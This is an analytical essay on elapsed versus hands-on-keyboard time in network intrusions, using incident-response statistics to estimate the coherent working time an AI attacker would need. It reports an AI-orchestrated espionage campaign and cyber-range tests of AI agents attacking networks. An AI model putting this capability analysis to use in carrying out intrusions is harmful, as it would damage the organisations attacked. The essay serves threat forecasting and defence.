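# How much of a months-long network intrusion is active work, and what that implies for AI attackers

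## Elapsed time, working time and the question about AI attackers

A network intrusion is unauthorised access to an organisation's computer systems. Security companies usually describe an intrusion by how long it lasted, which varies widely. Mandiant, the part of Google Cloud that investigates breaches for the victims, reported in its *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) that the median espionage case of 2025 went undetected for 122 days after the intruder's first access. Ransomware crews, who encrypt a victim's files and demand money to unlock them, move much faster. Huntress (2026), a company that monitors its customers' networks for attacks, reported that these crews took an average of 20 hours from first access to launching the ransomware.

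Both figures measure elapsed time. They include nights and weekends, hours when software copies files unattended, and possibly whole weeks when nothing happens. The time anyone spent working can be far shorter. A span of 122 days is 2,928 hours, but someone working full time would put in about 670, at the 167 working hours that METR (2026), a research organisation that tests the abilities of AI systems, counts as a month. So a lone full-time intruder with no other victims and no holidays would still be away from the keyboard for more than three quarters of the intrusion. A large team raises the total working time, since ten people working in parallel do ten hours of work in each hour.

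The distinction between elapsed time and working time matters because of forecasts about AI. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, described a campaign the company had detected that September. The attackers had used AI to carry out the intrusions, whereas earlier attackers had mostly asked it for advice. People still chose the targets, checked the output and made the key decisions, according to *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, by Irregular, a firm that tests AI models on security work. Irregular concluded that the models lacked the robustness and "strategic coherence" for a fully autonomous campaign. That conclusion applied to the models of 2025, and AI systems have improved a good deal since.

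Coherence here means keeping the goal, the plan and an accurate picture of the situation consistent over a long task. Staying coherent for all four months of a four-month intrusion would be very difficult for an AI attacker. If the intrusion requires only a few dozen hours of coherence, in pieces separated by long gaps, the task is much easier and some systems may already be close to managing it.

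### What happens in an intrusion

In January 2016 Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, gave a public talk about how the unit broke into networks. *NSA's TAO Head on Internet Offense and Defense* (Schneier on Security, 2016) lists the six phases he described: reconnaissance, initial exploitation, establishing persistence, installing tools, moving laterally, and collecting, removing and exploiting the data.

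Four broader phases are enough for estimating labour. The intruder first gains access through a software flaw, a stolen password or a deceived employee. The intruder then explores the network to learn which machines exist, who administers them and where the valuable data is. Next, the intruder spreads from the first compromised machine to others, usually gaining privileges along the way. The last phase is theft or damage, and ransomware crews tend to do both. Huntress found that most of the crews it studied copied data out immediately before they started the encryption.

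Joyce's "persistence" happens alongside all four. It means keeping a way back into the network, which lets an intruder leave before the work is done. Without it, the intruder would have to finish in one sitting or break in again.

Real intrusions do not follow the phases in order. A spy may return to the theft phase every week for a year. An intrusion can also involve almost no spread. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) described espionage groups that stay on routers and similar equipment at the edge of a network and intercept data and passwords as they pass, with no need to go deeper into workstations or servers. Such an intrusion could last for months while software does most of the collecting.

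### Who does the work

Different people can handle different phases, at least in organised crime. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency describe the division of labour in *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*. An access broker gathers or buys ways into many organisations, tests that they work, estimates what each victim is worth and sells the good accesses for thousands of dollars each. An affiliate buys access from a broker or gains it themselves, then carries out the attack with ransomware rented from another group. That group also provides a site for publishing stolen files, and often a channel for talking to the victim, in return for a share of the ransom.

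An operator is the person working hands-on inside the victim's network. Affiliates often do this themselves, but some gangs have employed operators. Most of those at Conti, a large ransomware group that broke up in 2022, apparently earned a salary plus commission. Negotiators deal with the victim afterwards. Europol's *Ransomware groups business structure*, a one-page chart, lists negotiators in the same column as penetration testers, system administrators, recruiters and a human resources department.

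All this makes it harder to estimate the work in an intrusion from how long it lasted. The negotiator's work begins after the encryption. Much of the broker's work is sifting through victims who are never attacked, and it is hard to say how much of that work should count towards the one who is.

The hand-off between broker and buyer has also become faster. Mandiant found that the median time from a first infection to a second group having access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, which leaves little time for a human decision. Mandiant attributes the change to brokers installing their partner's tools during the initial infection, so that the partner can start whenever it likes. It describes the initial access as often "non-interactive" and contrasts it with the hands-on-keyboard operations that come later. From here on, hands-on-keyboard work means time in which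 an operator is issuing actions inside the victim's network and reading the results. An intrusion can be hours or days old before this work begins.

### Two clocks and a third unit

The two headline measures, dwell time and time-to-ransom, both start at an intruder's first access. Dwell time is the number of days until the intrusion is detected, and time-to-ransom is the time until ransomware is launched. The attacker chooses when time-to-ransom ends, but dwell time depends heavily on the defender, because a better security team shortens it without changing how fast the intruder works.

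A case from December 2024 shows that either measure can be a poor guide to effort. Huntress' *For Ransomware, Time (to Ransom) is Money* describes an attack on a healthcare organisation in which a machine under the attacker's control had access to an account for a little over nine minutes on 22 December. Six days later, an administrator's account was used to move quickly through the network, and encryption followed. The elapsed time was six days, but the activity Huntress describes amounts to those nine minutes and a burst at the end. The attacker may also have been active in between without leaving a trace, since Huntress warns that its software is sometimes missing from part of a network and that intruders switch off logs.

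AI systems are usually measured by their time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a system completes at a stated success rate, most often 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays skilled professionals to attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI systems then attempt the same tasks. For each system, METR fits a curve relating its chance of success to the human time, and the horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

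A two-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, measured by how long a person would take to do it. METR says it does not mean that the system can run by itself for two hours, though people often read it that way. AI systems typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a person.

The claim that a months-long intrusion needs an AI with a months-long time horizon is wrong because it mixes two units. A month of intrusion is about 730 hours of elapsed time, while a month of time horizon is 167 hours of skilled work. Even a single operator who works every office hour is active for less than a quarter of the elapsed time, and one who works fewer hours is active for even less.

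Suppose, purely for illustration, that the people behind a 122-day intrusion spent 30 hours at the keyboard. The figure to compare with a time horizon would then be 30 hours, plus any time the operation needed elsewhere for preparation and reading stolen data, rather than the 2,928 hours that elapsed or the roughly 670 hours of full-time work that would fit in that period. METR regards its measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with its current tasks. A 30-hour requirement is about twice that limit, still close to what METR can measure, but a 670-hour requirement is about forty times the limit, and forecasters could only extrapolate that far.

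Even a correct total of working hours may overstate the length of the task. METR counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because they could be divided among a thousand people. Its example of a long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier attempts. An intrusion probably includes both kinds of work. Sorting through stolen documents is easy to divide among people, but working out why a route through the network has stopped working is not.

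One of the main researchers on METR's original time-horizon study called speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught", partly because METR's tasks are self-contained while most months-long human work requires collaboration. A ransomware operation involving a broker, an affiliate and a negotiator also requires collaboration.

### Two answers to test

One answer to the question about AI attackers, the sparse-work answer, is that a long campaign is a modest amount of work spread over months, so it is less difficult than its length suggests. The edge-device cases fit this answer well, and so does one of Joyce's remarks from 2016. Fortune (2016) reported that he told his audience that government hackers rely on secret software flaws less than people think, because it is easier and less risky to wait and exploit common bugs in unpatched systems. That kind of waiting takes very little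 work, since a script can check once a day whether a flaw has appeared, and an AI system need not be running in the meantime.

The patience answer is that waiting, monitoring and adapting over months are the hard part. Joyce's remarks can support this view too. "We'll poke and poke and wait and wait until we get in," he said, in The Register (2016). He attributed his unit's success to knowing a network better than the people who built it, and that knowledge goes out of date as administrators make changes. EDUCAUSE Review's *Fast-Forward*, a summary of the same talk, cites his example of a supplier who asks for special access over a weekend to fix a problem. An intruder who checks the network once a month will miss that weekend. Criminals may also be learning to wait. According to Huntress' *2026 Cyber Threat Report* (2026), ransomware crews "slowed down on purpose" to stay hidden and study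 their victims, though only from 17 hours to 20.

In his testimony, Joyce gave no figure for hours worked, and the poking and waiting he described happen before the intruder gets in, so dwell time excludes them. If that is when attackers are patient, an intrusion's recorded length could understate the total effort while overstating the work done inside the network.

Tests of AI systems seem at first to favour the patience answer. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) tested leading AI systems in realistic practice networks, where they completed a fair share of the attack tasks but struggled with long chains of work after entry. *RangeFactory* (2026) used 1,148 practice networks in which agents had to use each compromised position to reach the next part of the network. Early success was much more common than sustained progress. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, from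 the UK's AI Security Institute, also tests long chains of work, using a 32-step attack on a simulated company.

These tests, though, measure difficulty with long chains of dependent steps. A skilled person might complete such a chain in a few days, and a system that fails at it would fail whether the steps came minutes or weeks apart. The results are therefore evidence of how much connected work an AI attacker can manage, but hardly any evidence of whether long gaps between steps make that work harder. One finding in *AgentCyberRange* is more relevant to the effect of those gaps. The AI systems left warning signs when they faced active defences, and an intruder who means to stay for months gives defenders more time to find those signs.

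The dispute therefore depends on what happens in the gaps between active work. If an operator who comes back after three weeks can carry on with good notes and a fresh look at the network, the gap adds almost nothing to the difficulty, for a person or for an AI system. If the operator had to keep watching throughout, or if the plan went out of date in ways that notes could not capture, then the elapsed time reflects some real difficulty. The answer could easily differ between a ransomware attack and long-term spying on a ministry.

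An analyst can estimate the active work in an intrusion, and what it implies for AI attackers, in five steps. The first is to choose whether to count hands-on-keyboard hours alone or the labour of everyone involved. The second is to set a ceiling from the elapsed time and the number of people, and a floor from the recorded activity. The third is to reconstruct the working hours from the timestamps in an incident timeline. The fourth is to check the result against records of another kind, such as a criminal group's leaked messages about shifts and pay. The fifth is to convert the result into a requirement on an AI system, specifying how long a stretch of connected work it must complete, how reliably, and how many times it must resume after a gap.

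## What counts as work and what counts as waiting

*Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) proposes measuring security by the attacker's effort rather than by elapsed time. The paper builds on the way engineers measure reliability, as the chance of getting through a given period without a failure. Time is a poor measure for deliberate attacks, because a system that nobody is attacking can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort here includes money, skill and experience as well as working time, and it covers learning done away from the target or on a different system.

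Working time is the part of effort that an analyst can compare with an AI system's time horizon. To count it, the analyst needs rules about which hours are work.

### Five kinds of time

The hours of an intrusion fall into five categories. A builder refitting a kitchen spends time in all five.

| Category | What it covers | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Hands-on-keyboard work | An operator issues actions inside the victim's network and reads the results | Fitting the cupboards |
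| Off-network work | People work on the intrusion elsewhere: preparing tools, reading stolen data, planning | Cutting the worktop back at the workshop |
| Unattended machine time | Software runs without an operator, as in a long data transfer | A dehumidifier drying the plaster overnight |
| Monitoring | A person or a script checks at intervals for a change, such as a new login or a defender's reaction | Looking in to see whether the plaster is dry |
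| Waiting | Neither people nor attack software advance the operation | The tiles are on order |

Some hours fit two categories, since an operator can explore one machine while software copies files from another. The simplest rule is to count each hour under whichever of its categories is higher in the table, so an hour like that counts as hands-on-keyboard work.

Only the time spent checking a network counts as monitoring, and the time between checks is usually waiting. Someone who checks a network for five minutes a day over 100 days has done a little more than eight hours of monitoring. If a script runs the checks, nobody has to spend time on them until it finds something.

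Analysts should label an hour with no recorded activity as unknown rather than waiting, because the intruders may have been reading stolen files on their own machines, or the victim may have lost the logs. Missing logs were among the most common problems in *Nowhere, man* (2026), a study by the security company Sophos of 661 cases from the year to October 2025. Some firewalls kept only seven days of records by default, and a few kept only 24 hours.

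### Active share, and three totals for one case

Active share is hands-on-keyboard hours divided by all the hours between first access and the chosen end point. A hypothetical example shows how it differs from the other measures.

Two operators break into a network and finish ten days later. Each spends 12 hours at the keyboard, and four of those hours overlap. A colleague spends another 16 hours reading what they stole.

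The elapsed time is 240 hours, and one operator's time is 12 hours. The person-hours, which add up everyone's work, come to 12 + 12 + 16 = 40. For the active share, the four overlapping hours count once, because otherwise a big enough team could exceed 100%. At least one operator was therefore at the keyboard for 12 + 12 − 4 = 20 hours, and the active share is 20 ÷ 240, or about 8%.

Defenders had 240 hours to notice the intrusion, the gang paid for 40 hours of labour, and neither operator had to do more than 12 hours of keyboard work. An AI system that replaced all three people would have closer to 40 hours of work, minus the time they spent briefing each other.

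The active share depends as much on the end point as on the hours of work, so it means little unless the end point is stated. If the defenders find the intrusion 20 days after the operators finish, and the analyst counts up to detection, the elapsed time becomes 720 hours and the active share drops below 3%, even though the operators did the same amount of work.

### Measuring effort with student attackers

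Two of the researchers behind the effort proposal then joined colleagues at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden to try measuring effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes the pilot experiment, in which final-year master's students attacked a university system of 22 workstations and a file server while other people went on using it. The students had ordinary accounts and physical access to the workstations. They filled in a report for each attack, giving the time they had spent and what they hoped to gain, and a separate report for each successful breach.

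The researchers planned for each student to do three to five days of effective work over two to four weeks. With eight-hour days, that is 24 to 40 hours of work in 336 to 672 hours, or between 4% and 12% of the elapsed time. The planned work included time away from the keyboard, so the active share would have been lower.

The experiment ran for seven weeks. Of the 22 people at the first briefing, 13 sent in at least one report. Together they filed 37 attack reports and 25 breach reports, almost half of them in the first few days. The system logged more than 73,000 commands and programs from the attackers, but software issued most of them automatically. One password-guessing program ran on 22 workstations in parallel for about 24 hours, a total of about 528 machine-hours. The student running it only had to set it up and check on it.

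Olovsson and colleagues found that effort took several forms, which were hard to combine into one number. Sometimes the student attackers were actively working, and sometimes they left software running and checked the results now and then. They also set up what the researchers called "dormant" attacks, which did nothing until another user happened to trigger them.

The students' time reports were poor. Some included planning, while others counted only time spent interacting with the system. Several students ran more than one attack at once and found it hard to divide their hours between them. Some reports had no dates. Some of their off-network work went unrecorded even though they were cooperative volunteers with a form to record it on, so an investigator who has only the victim's logs will see very little of such work.

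*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. The chance of success is small in the learning phase, considerably higher in the standard attack phase, and small again in the innovative attack phase. *Security intrusion process* (1997) proposes the same phases, based on an experiment in which undergraduates attacked a distributed computer system while researchers continuously recorded their activity. In an earlier pilot, about two thirds of the methods were standard ones, which relied on existing software or on weaknesses the students already knew about.

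The main numerical finding from 1997 is that the times between breaches in the standard phase followed an exponential distribution. The probability of going a time *t* without a breach is then e^(−λt), where λ is the average rate of breaches, so the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same however long the attacker has already gone without one.

If that held for real intrusions, this part of the work would resemble a series of separate attempts, and an attacker would lose little by pausing between them. That would matter for the argument about AI, but the finding does not extend to the other two phases. It also depends on attackers remembering what they have learned, since one who forgot it during a break would presumably have to go back to the learning phase.

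The results transfer poorly to a long intrusion by professionals. In the pilot, the most popular method worked only for someone sitting at a workstation, and all nine students who tried it succeeded. Almost nobody was defending the system, and its administrator took only one action that was definitely a response to an attacker. The students risked no real punishment. Some stopped once they had full control of the server, disappointed that it had been so easy, whereas a spy or an extortionist would still have to find the data and get it out. The experiments therefore cover breaking in and gaining privileges, but are of very little use for estimating how much work it takes to stay for months.

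The students' hours also don't give a reliable lower or upper bound for professionals. Some students had to read manuals before trying a method that others could use immediately. *Time-to-Compromise Model for Cyber Risk Reduction Estimation* (McQueen, Boyer and colleagues, 2005) accounts for this kind of variation by making the expected time to compromise a component depend on the attacker's skill as well as the component's known weaknesses. An analyst can use the students' categories with some confidence, but not their ratios.

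### Hand-offs and queues

Intruders wait for six main reasons. They may be handing access over to another group, working through a queue of other victims, holding the attack until a chosen hour, waiting for an event in the victim's network, going slowly to avoid notice, or keeping idle access after they have what they came for. Some of these waits require more of the intruder's attention than others.

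Handing off access to another attacker takes hardly any active work. While looking for a buyer, an access broker may check that a stolen password still works, which could take only minutes, but nobody has to watch the victim. Huntress found suspicious account activity at least seven days before the ransomware in around 17% of incidents, and suggests that brokers were testing stolen credentials early.

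Hand-offs have become more important. According to Kutscher, attackers got in through an earlier compromise in 30% of the ransomware operations Mandiant investigated in 2025, twice the share of the year before. The evidence on how long hand-offs take seems contradictory. Mandiant's median hand-off time fell to 22 seconds in 2025, but Huntress reported longer pauses in attacks for the same year, which it thinks "likely signal slower handoffs".

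Both findings can be true, because the two companies probably measure to different end points. Brokers now often install the buyer's tools in advance, so Mandiant's 22 seconds may be the time until those tools arrive. Huntress measures the time until ransomware activity begins. If the tools arrive after 22 seconds and the buyer logs in 12 hours later, the hand-off takes 22 seconds by the first definition and at least 12 hours by the second.

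The mix of cases could also produce the difference. Huntress found that most operations using ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message persuades a user to run the attacker's code, passed immediately to a ransomware team. A variant that poses as a check for human users often came with a delay of 6 to 16 hours. Delays varied just as much where intruders had used remote-management software, which IT departments use to control machines from a distance. Half the ransomware activity came within an hour with one product, while the gap was typically 18 to 32 hours with two others.

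A median may not reflect a slow minority at all. If six hand-offs take 22 seconds and five take 16 hours, the median is 22 seconds but the average is more than seven hours. Huntress' headline time-to-ransom is an average, so slow cases pull it up. Huntress' charts of these delays stop at 48 hours, so they omit the longest waits.

However, Huntress infers the slow hand-offs from the pauses, and a queue of other victims would produce the same pauses. Huntress says that groups are taking on larger workloads. While a victim waits in a queue, nobody needs to think about it. The operator may be working full time on someone else's network, so a low active share for one victim doesn't show that the attacker is idle.

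The 22-second figure is almost irrelevant to estimating labour. Estimates should count hands-on-keyboard time from the operator's first interactive action, regardless of when the tools arrived.

### The choice of hour

An intruder who is ready to launch may wait until the victim's staff have gone home. The wait takes no attention, although a careful operator would probably check the network again before starting.

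Sophos found that attackers launched 88.1% of ransomware outside business hours, which it defines as 8am to 6pm, Monday to Friday, in the victim's local time. Business hours fill only 50 of the week's 168 hours, so attacks launched at random would fall outside them 70% of the time. The excess is about 18 percentage points, and a launch was about three times as likely in any given hour outside business hours as in an hour inside them. For data theft, the off-hours share was 78.85%, which makes theft only about 1.6 times as likely in an off-hour.

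Sophos' chart of 321 attacks of several types between January 2023 and October 2025 shows a clearer sign that attackers prefer night. Of those attacks, 37.1% began between 11pm and 3am, which is a sixth of the day.

The attackers' own working hours may explain part of this. An operator eight hours ahead of the victim who works from 8am to 6pm is active between midnight and 10am by the victim's clock. Eight of those ten hours are outside the victim's business hours, so 80% of the operator's working time would be off-hours even if they weren't trying to avoid anyone.

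Time zones cannot easily explain the pattern across the week, though. Sophos found that off-hours ransomware attacks were distributed almost evenly over all seven days, with a slight rise on Thursdays and Fridays. Attackers who worked only Monday to Friday would have left a gap at the weekend. The even distribution also doesn't fit attackers who were mainly waiting for empty offices, since they should have favoured weekends. A weekday has 14 off-hours and a weekend day has 24, so off-hours attacks were more frequent per hour on weekdays than at weekends.

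Sorting the attacks by the victim's time zone would help distinguish the two explanations. If attackers choose the victim's night, the peak should come at the same local time everywhere. If they keep to their own working hours, it should come at the same universal time, and so at different local times in different time zones. Sophos' chart shows only local times, for victims around the world.

Either way, this waiting is limited. An intruder who is ready at 8am and only wants to avoid business hours waits ten hours. That would be half of a 20-hour ransomware attack but about a third of one percent of a 122-day intrusion, so the choice of hour can explain almost none of the length of a months-long intrusion.

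### Waiting for an event, going slowly and keeping idle access

Some intruders can't continue until something happens in the victim's network, such as an administrator logging in. The dormant attacks in the Swedish pilot depended on such an event, and in one of them the victim still hadn't acted when the experiment ended. Software can often watch for the event. Whether a person must be available depends on how long the opportunity lasts. A new password may be useful for weeks, but the supplier's weekend access in Joyce's example would have ended by Monday.

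An intruder who spreads a day's actions over a month to avoid notice is doing more than waiting. They have to keep track of the plan and check for signs that the defenders have reacted. The checks are intermittent, but the intruder cannot go long without one while the operation is under way.

Slow work can look like waiting. Huntress describes ransomware crews as "low and slow" partly because they use manual techniques with several steps and prepare more, and partly because they spend longer finding and copying data. So some of the recent increase in time-to-ransom is probably extra work. Sophos thinks attackers are now "likely moving as fast as they can" once inside. The two companies disagree about motive, but neither describes ransomware crews spending months going slowly.

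Spies sometimes keep working during the months they stay in a network. *The 4th in the 5th* (2017), an essay on time in hacking operations from the threat-intelligence company Recorded Future, points out that political and military espionage needs frequent activity to collect new material. Such an intrusion alternates between work and waiting. Keeping access after the work is finished, or planting it in civilian infrastructure for use in a future war, is closer to pure waiting.

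Idle access does not need continuous attention, but someone has to check it from time to time and repair it if necessary. Recorded Future argues that defenders may discover an idle intruder, and that changes to the network threaten long-term access more than security tools do. For example, administrators may replace a machine without carrying over the hidden software, or install monitoring where there was none before. Each check takes a little work and risks discovery. An intruder who never checks avoids both, but may find when the access is needed that it stopped working a year earlier.

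## What dwell-time statistics show and what they leave out

Security companies publish most of the figures on how long intrusions last, and each company calculates them from its own cases, which vary a lot. Mandiant investigated breaches in more than 16 industries in 2025, while Sophos' cases came mostly from small firms. The companies also use different events to mark the start and end of the period they measure.

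### The figures for 2025

In Mandiant's 2025 incident investigations, which took more than 500,000 hours, the median dwell time was 14 days, up from 11 the year before. For espionage, the median was 122 days. Intrusions involving BRICKSTORM, a hidden entry point that intruders install on network equipment, lasted 393 days on average. That average is not directly comparable with the 122-day median.

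Mandiant's median dwell time fell 93%, from 146 days in 2015 to 10 days in 2023, according to SecurityWeek. Better detection would produce a fall like that even if intruders were doing just as much work, and so would a growing share of ransomware, which victims almost always notice.

The median dwell time in Sophos' 661 cases was three days. It was five days where the victim called in Sophos' incident responders and two days where Sophos was already monitoring the network. Sophos also found that intruders took a median of 3.4 hours to go after Active Directory, the system that manages accounts and permissions on most Windows networks. That was down from 11 hours in the previous year's report, according to SecurityBrief UK. Data theft came 78.8 hours after the start of the attack and less than two hours before detection, though Sophos does not state whether those figures are medians or averages.

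Huntress reported an average time-to-ransom of 20 hours, up from 17 in 2024, but announced the figure without saying how many attacks the average was based on. The company protects more than 230,000 organisations, but ransomware made up only 5% of the incidents it saw in 2025.

Two other companies publish figures on speed. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) covers more than 750 major incidents. In the fastest of them, attackers went from first access to data theft in 72 minutes, about a quarter of the time the fastest took a year earlier. CrowdStrike (2026) measures "breakout time", the time from first access until the intruder moves to another machine. For criminal groups it averaged 29 minutes in 2025, and the fastest took 27 seconds. In August 2026 CrowdStrike described a group that went from taking over an account to stealing data in under five minutes.

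| Measure | Clock starts | Clock stops | Figure for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, CrowdStrike | First access | Intruder moves to another machine | 29 minutes (average) |
| Time to directory server, Sophos | First access | First attempt on Active Directory | 3.4 hours (median) |
| Time-to-ransom, Huntress | First access | Ransomware fully deployed | 20 hours (average) |
| Time to data theft, Sophos | Start of the attack | Data leaves the network | 78.8 hours |
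| Dwell time, Sophos | Start of the attack | Detection | 3 days (median) |
| Dwell time, Mandiant | First access | Detection | 14 days (median) |

The rows in the table come from different intrusions, so they don't form a single timeline. Ransomware appears at 20 hours and data theft at 78.8, although most crews steal the data before they encrypt it. This is probably because Sophos timed theft in attacks of every type, while Huntress timed only ransomware, and the two companies have different customers. Sophos' figures of 3.4 hours to reach the directory server and 78.8 hours to take the data may also come from different subsets of its cases, so subtracting one from the other would not show how long a typical intruder spent between the two steps.

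### When the clock starts late

A company can only time an intrusion from the earliest activity it finds or chooses to count. Huntress' figures suggest that it often starts timing late. The company found suspicious account activity at least seven days (168 hours) before the ransomware in about 17% of incidents. Even if all the other attacks took no time, the average would be at least 0.17 × 168, or about 29 hours, which is more than the 20 hours Huntress reported. So if both figures cover the same attacks, Huntress must have left the early activity out of at least some of its timings.

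Including the omitted time would raise the average considerably. If 17% of attacks lasted at least 168 hours and the other 83% averaged 20 hours, the overall average would be at least 0.83 × 20 + 0.17 × 168, or about 45 hours. The attackers' labour would hardly change, because a broker would probably spend most of the extra time waiting for someone to buy a stolen password.

Stolen passwords cause the same uncertainty in Sophos' data. In 42% of cases, Sophos could establish only that the intruder had used compromised credentials, and it warns that somebody could have stolen them long before. An analyst might reasonably measure dwell time from either the theft of the password or its first use, and the two figures could differ by months.

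Short log retention creates a worse problem in long intrusions. Mandiant describes 90 days as the standard period for keeping logs. A victim who keeps logs for 90 days has lost those from the first 303 days of a 393-day intrusion, or 77% of it. Investigators may find other traces that help date the break-in, but Mandiant says victims are left unable to identify how the intruder got in.

The missing logs could also distort an estimate of how many hours the intruder worked. An intruder has to break in and learn the network first, so the lost months may include some of the busiest days. Suppose an analyst finds ten hours of activity in the last 90 days and assumes the same rate throughout. The estimate for all 393 days would be about 44 hours. If the intruder had also spent 60 hours exploring the network in the first month, the true total would be at least 70 hours. The estimate could instead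 be too high if the intruder had left most of the data theft until the end.

### When detection stops the clock

Dwell time depends on who notices the intrusion. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, outsiders told them in 34%, and the attackers told them in the other 14%. According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, the median dwell time was about nine days when victims found the intrusion and 25 days when outsiders did. In 2024, the median for intrusions found by outsiders was 11 days. Intruders seem unlikely to have changed their working habits that much in a year. More likely, outsiders reported a different set of intrusions or took longer to find them.

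Ransomware crews often reveal the intrusion themselves because they want to be paid. Mandiant found that the attackers notified the victim in 44% of ransomware cases. Dwell time in those cases is close to the time from break-in to ransom demand. A spy has no reason to notify the victim, so dwell time keeps growing until somebody notices the intrusion, even if the spy finished months earlier.

The share of dwell time that comes after the attacker's work is done therefore varies by type of crime. In Sophos' cases, detection came less than two hours after the theft, and Huntress often sees theft within the last six hours of a ransomware attack. For extortion, then, the recorded length mostly covers a period when the attackers still had something left to do, though they may have been waiting for much of it. We can't assume the same for espionage.

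Mandiant's data contain an even clearer case of equal dwell times with unequal work. North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs under false identities, had the same median dwell time as spies, 122 days. The IT workers presumably have to do their jobs to keep them, which would take about 700 hours at 40 hours a week for 122 days. A spy who checked a hidden entry point for one hour a week would spend about 17 hours over the same period, one-fortieth as much.

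### Medians over mixed crimes

A median dwell time that combines spies, extortionists and fake employees may not describe any of them. If 60 of 100 intrusions were extortion cases lasting two days and 40 were espionage cases lasting 120 days, the median would be two days and the average about 49, although no intrusion lasted close to 49 days. If the proportions were reversed, the median would rise to 120 days even though neither kind of attacker had changed speed.

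Real dwell times are more spread out, so their medians change more gradually. Still, a change in the mix of cases could explain the rise from 11 to 14 days in Mandiant's overall figure. Mandiant thinks the rise probably reflects the number of espionage and North Korean IT worker cases. Kutscher, a vice president at the company, instead attributes it to "growing sophistication, particularly in evading defenses". Both explanations could be partly right. Espionage groups doubled from 8% to 16% of all groups Mandiant encountered, which supports the company's explanation, though this counts groups rather than intrusions.

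Attackers had even less to do with the fall in Sophos' median, from four days to two in the data for 2024. SecurityBrief UK reported that it fell because Sophos added cases from the networks it monitors. The latest median is three days, which Sophos calls a decrease, though its previous headline figure was two. The median for its incident-response cases alone is easier to interpret, and it fell 29% in a year, from about seven days to five. These figures can be compared over time only when they cover one kind of case, from one company that has not changed what it counts.

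### Intrusions missing from the data

Dwell-time statistics cover only intrusions that someone has found. They leave out intruders who are still inside undetected and those who finished and left without anyone noticing. This omission probably makes espionage intrusions look shorter than they are, because the quietest intruders are the hardest to find. We can infer little from it about the amount of work, since an undetected spy may have been busy every day or may have logged in twice.

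Incident-response companies also see only the cases that clients bring to them. Unit 42 (2026), Palo Alto Networks' response team, worked with large organisations whose own security staff had called for help. Intrusions that such staff handled alone are not in the data. At Sophos, by contrast, organisations with fewer than 1,000 employees supplied 84% of cases, and those with 250 or fewer supplied more than half. A small firm usually has fewer machines to explore and less data to search, so an intruder may finish sooner there than at a large one.

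In monitored networks, defenders remove some intruders before they finish. Sophos describes ransomware groups that had already stolen data by the time defenders stopped the encryption. The two-day median dwell time in these networks therefore includes unfinished operations and is a poor guide to how long a finished one takes.

Time-to-ransom has the opposite problem. It includes only the attacks that reached ransomware, so good defences can make attackers look faster by removing slow ones from the data. Suppose 100 fast crews each need ten hours and 100 slow crews each need 40, and defenders stop half of the slow ones. The completed attacks would average (100 × 10 + 50 × 40) ÷ 150, or 20 hours, compared with 25 if nobody had intervened.

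Groups that steal data and never encrypt anything have no time-to-ransom. These groups are becoming more common. Palo Alto Networks found that extortion involving encryption fell 15% in a year. If these groups work at a different pace from ransomware crews, time-to-ransom is becoming a worse guide to how quickly extortion groups work overall.

### Elapsed time as a ceiling

Despite these problems, elapsed time does limit the amount of hands-on-keyboard work. In *T* elapsed hours, *n* operators can do at most *n* × *T* person-hours of work. If an intrusion ends in ransomware 20 hours after first access, one operator can have spent at most 20 hours inside the network, and two operators at most 40 person-hours.

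| Elapsed time | One operator | Two operators | Three operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 minutes, the fastest thefts in Palo Alto Networks' cases | 1.2 | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| 20 hours, Huntress' average time-to-ransom | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| 78.8 hours, Sophos' time to data theft | 79 | 158 | 236 |
| 122 days, Mandiant's median for espionage | 2,928 | 5,856 | 8,784 |

The upper limit on hours worked is informative for the shorter intrusions but nearly useless for espionage, because almost any plausible amount of work over four months would fit under a limit of 2,928 hours.

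Assuming that people sleep lowers the upper limit on active work. An operator who sleeps eight hours in every 24 could work at most about 53 of the 78.8 hours before data theft. The victim's logs can lower the limit further. If they show that a 20-hour attack included a 12-hour pause in which the operators did nothing in the network, each operator could have worked there for at most eight hours. The analyst has to be sure that the pause was real, because missing logs can look the same.

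Adding operators raises the total labour but does not lengthen the longest chain of steps that each depend on the last. Those steps have to happen one after another, so three people working for 20 elapsed hours cannot complete a chain longer than 20 hours. An AI system that replaced all three might have 60 hours of work to do, but no chain of dependent steps inside the network would have taken the human team more than 20 hours. The 20-hour figure is therefore more useful for judging whether the system could stay coherent throughout the work.

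The 20-hour ceiling applies to the average, so individual attacks could have taken longer. But it limits how many could have been very long. If a quarter of attacks had taken 80 hours, the average would be 20 hours even if the rest had taken no time. So at most a quarter of the attacks can have lasted 80 hours or more, and at most a tenth can have lasted 200 or more.

The calculation covers only the measured dwell time, so it leaves out writing tools, buying access and studying the victim beforehand. It also leaves out off-network work during the intrusion, unless the analyst counts the people doing that work as well as the operators. If the measurement started late, as it probably did in some of Huntress' cases, it may also miss earlier work inside the network.

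An attack's elapsed time is a ceiling on the human labour that went into it, but if software or AI did some of the work, a person could need longer to reproduce the attack by hand. The 27-second breakout that CrowdStrike reported, for example, was surely automated, and a person might have needed much longer. METR measures time horizons in skilled-human working time, so elapsed time can understate how long an automated attack is on METR's scale.

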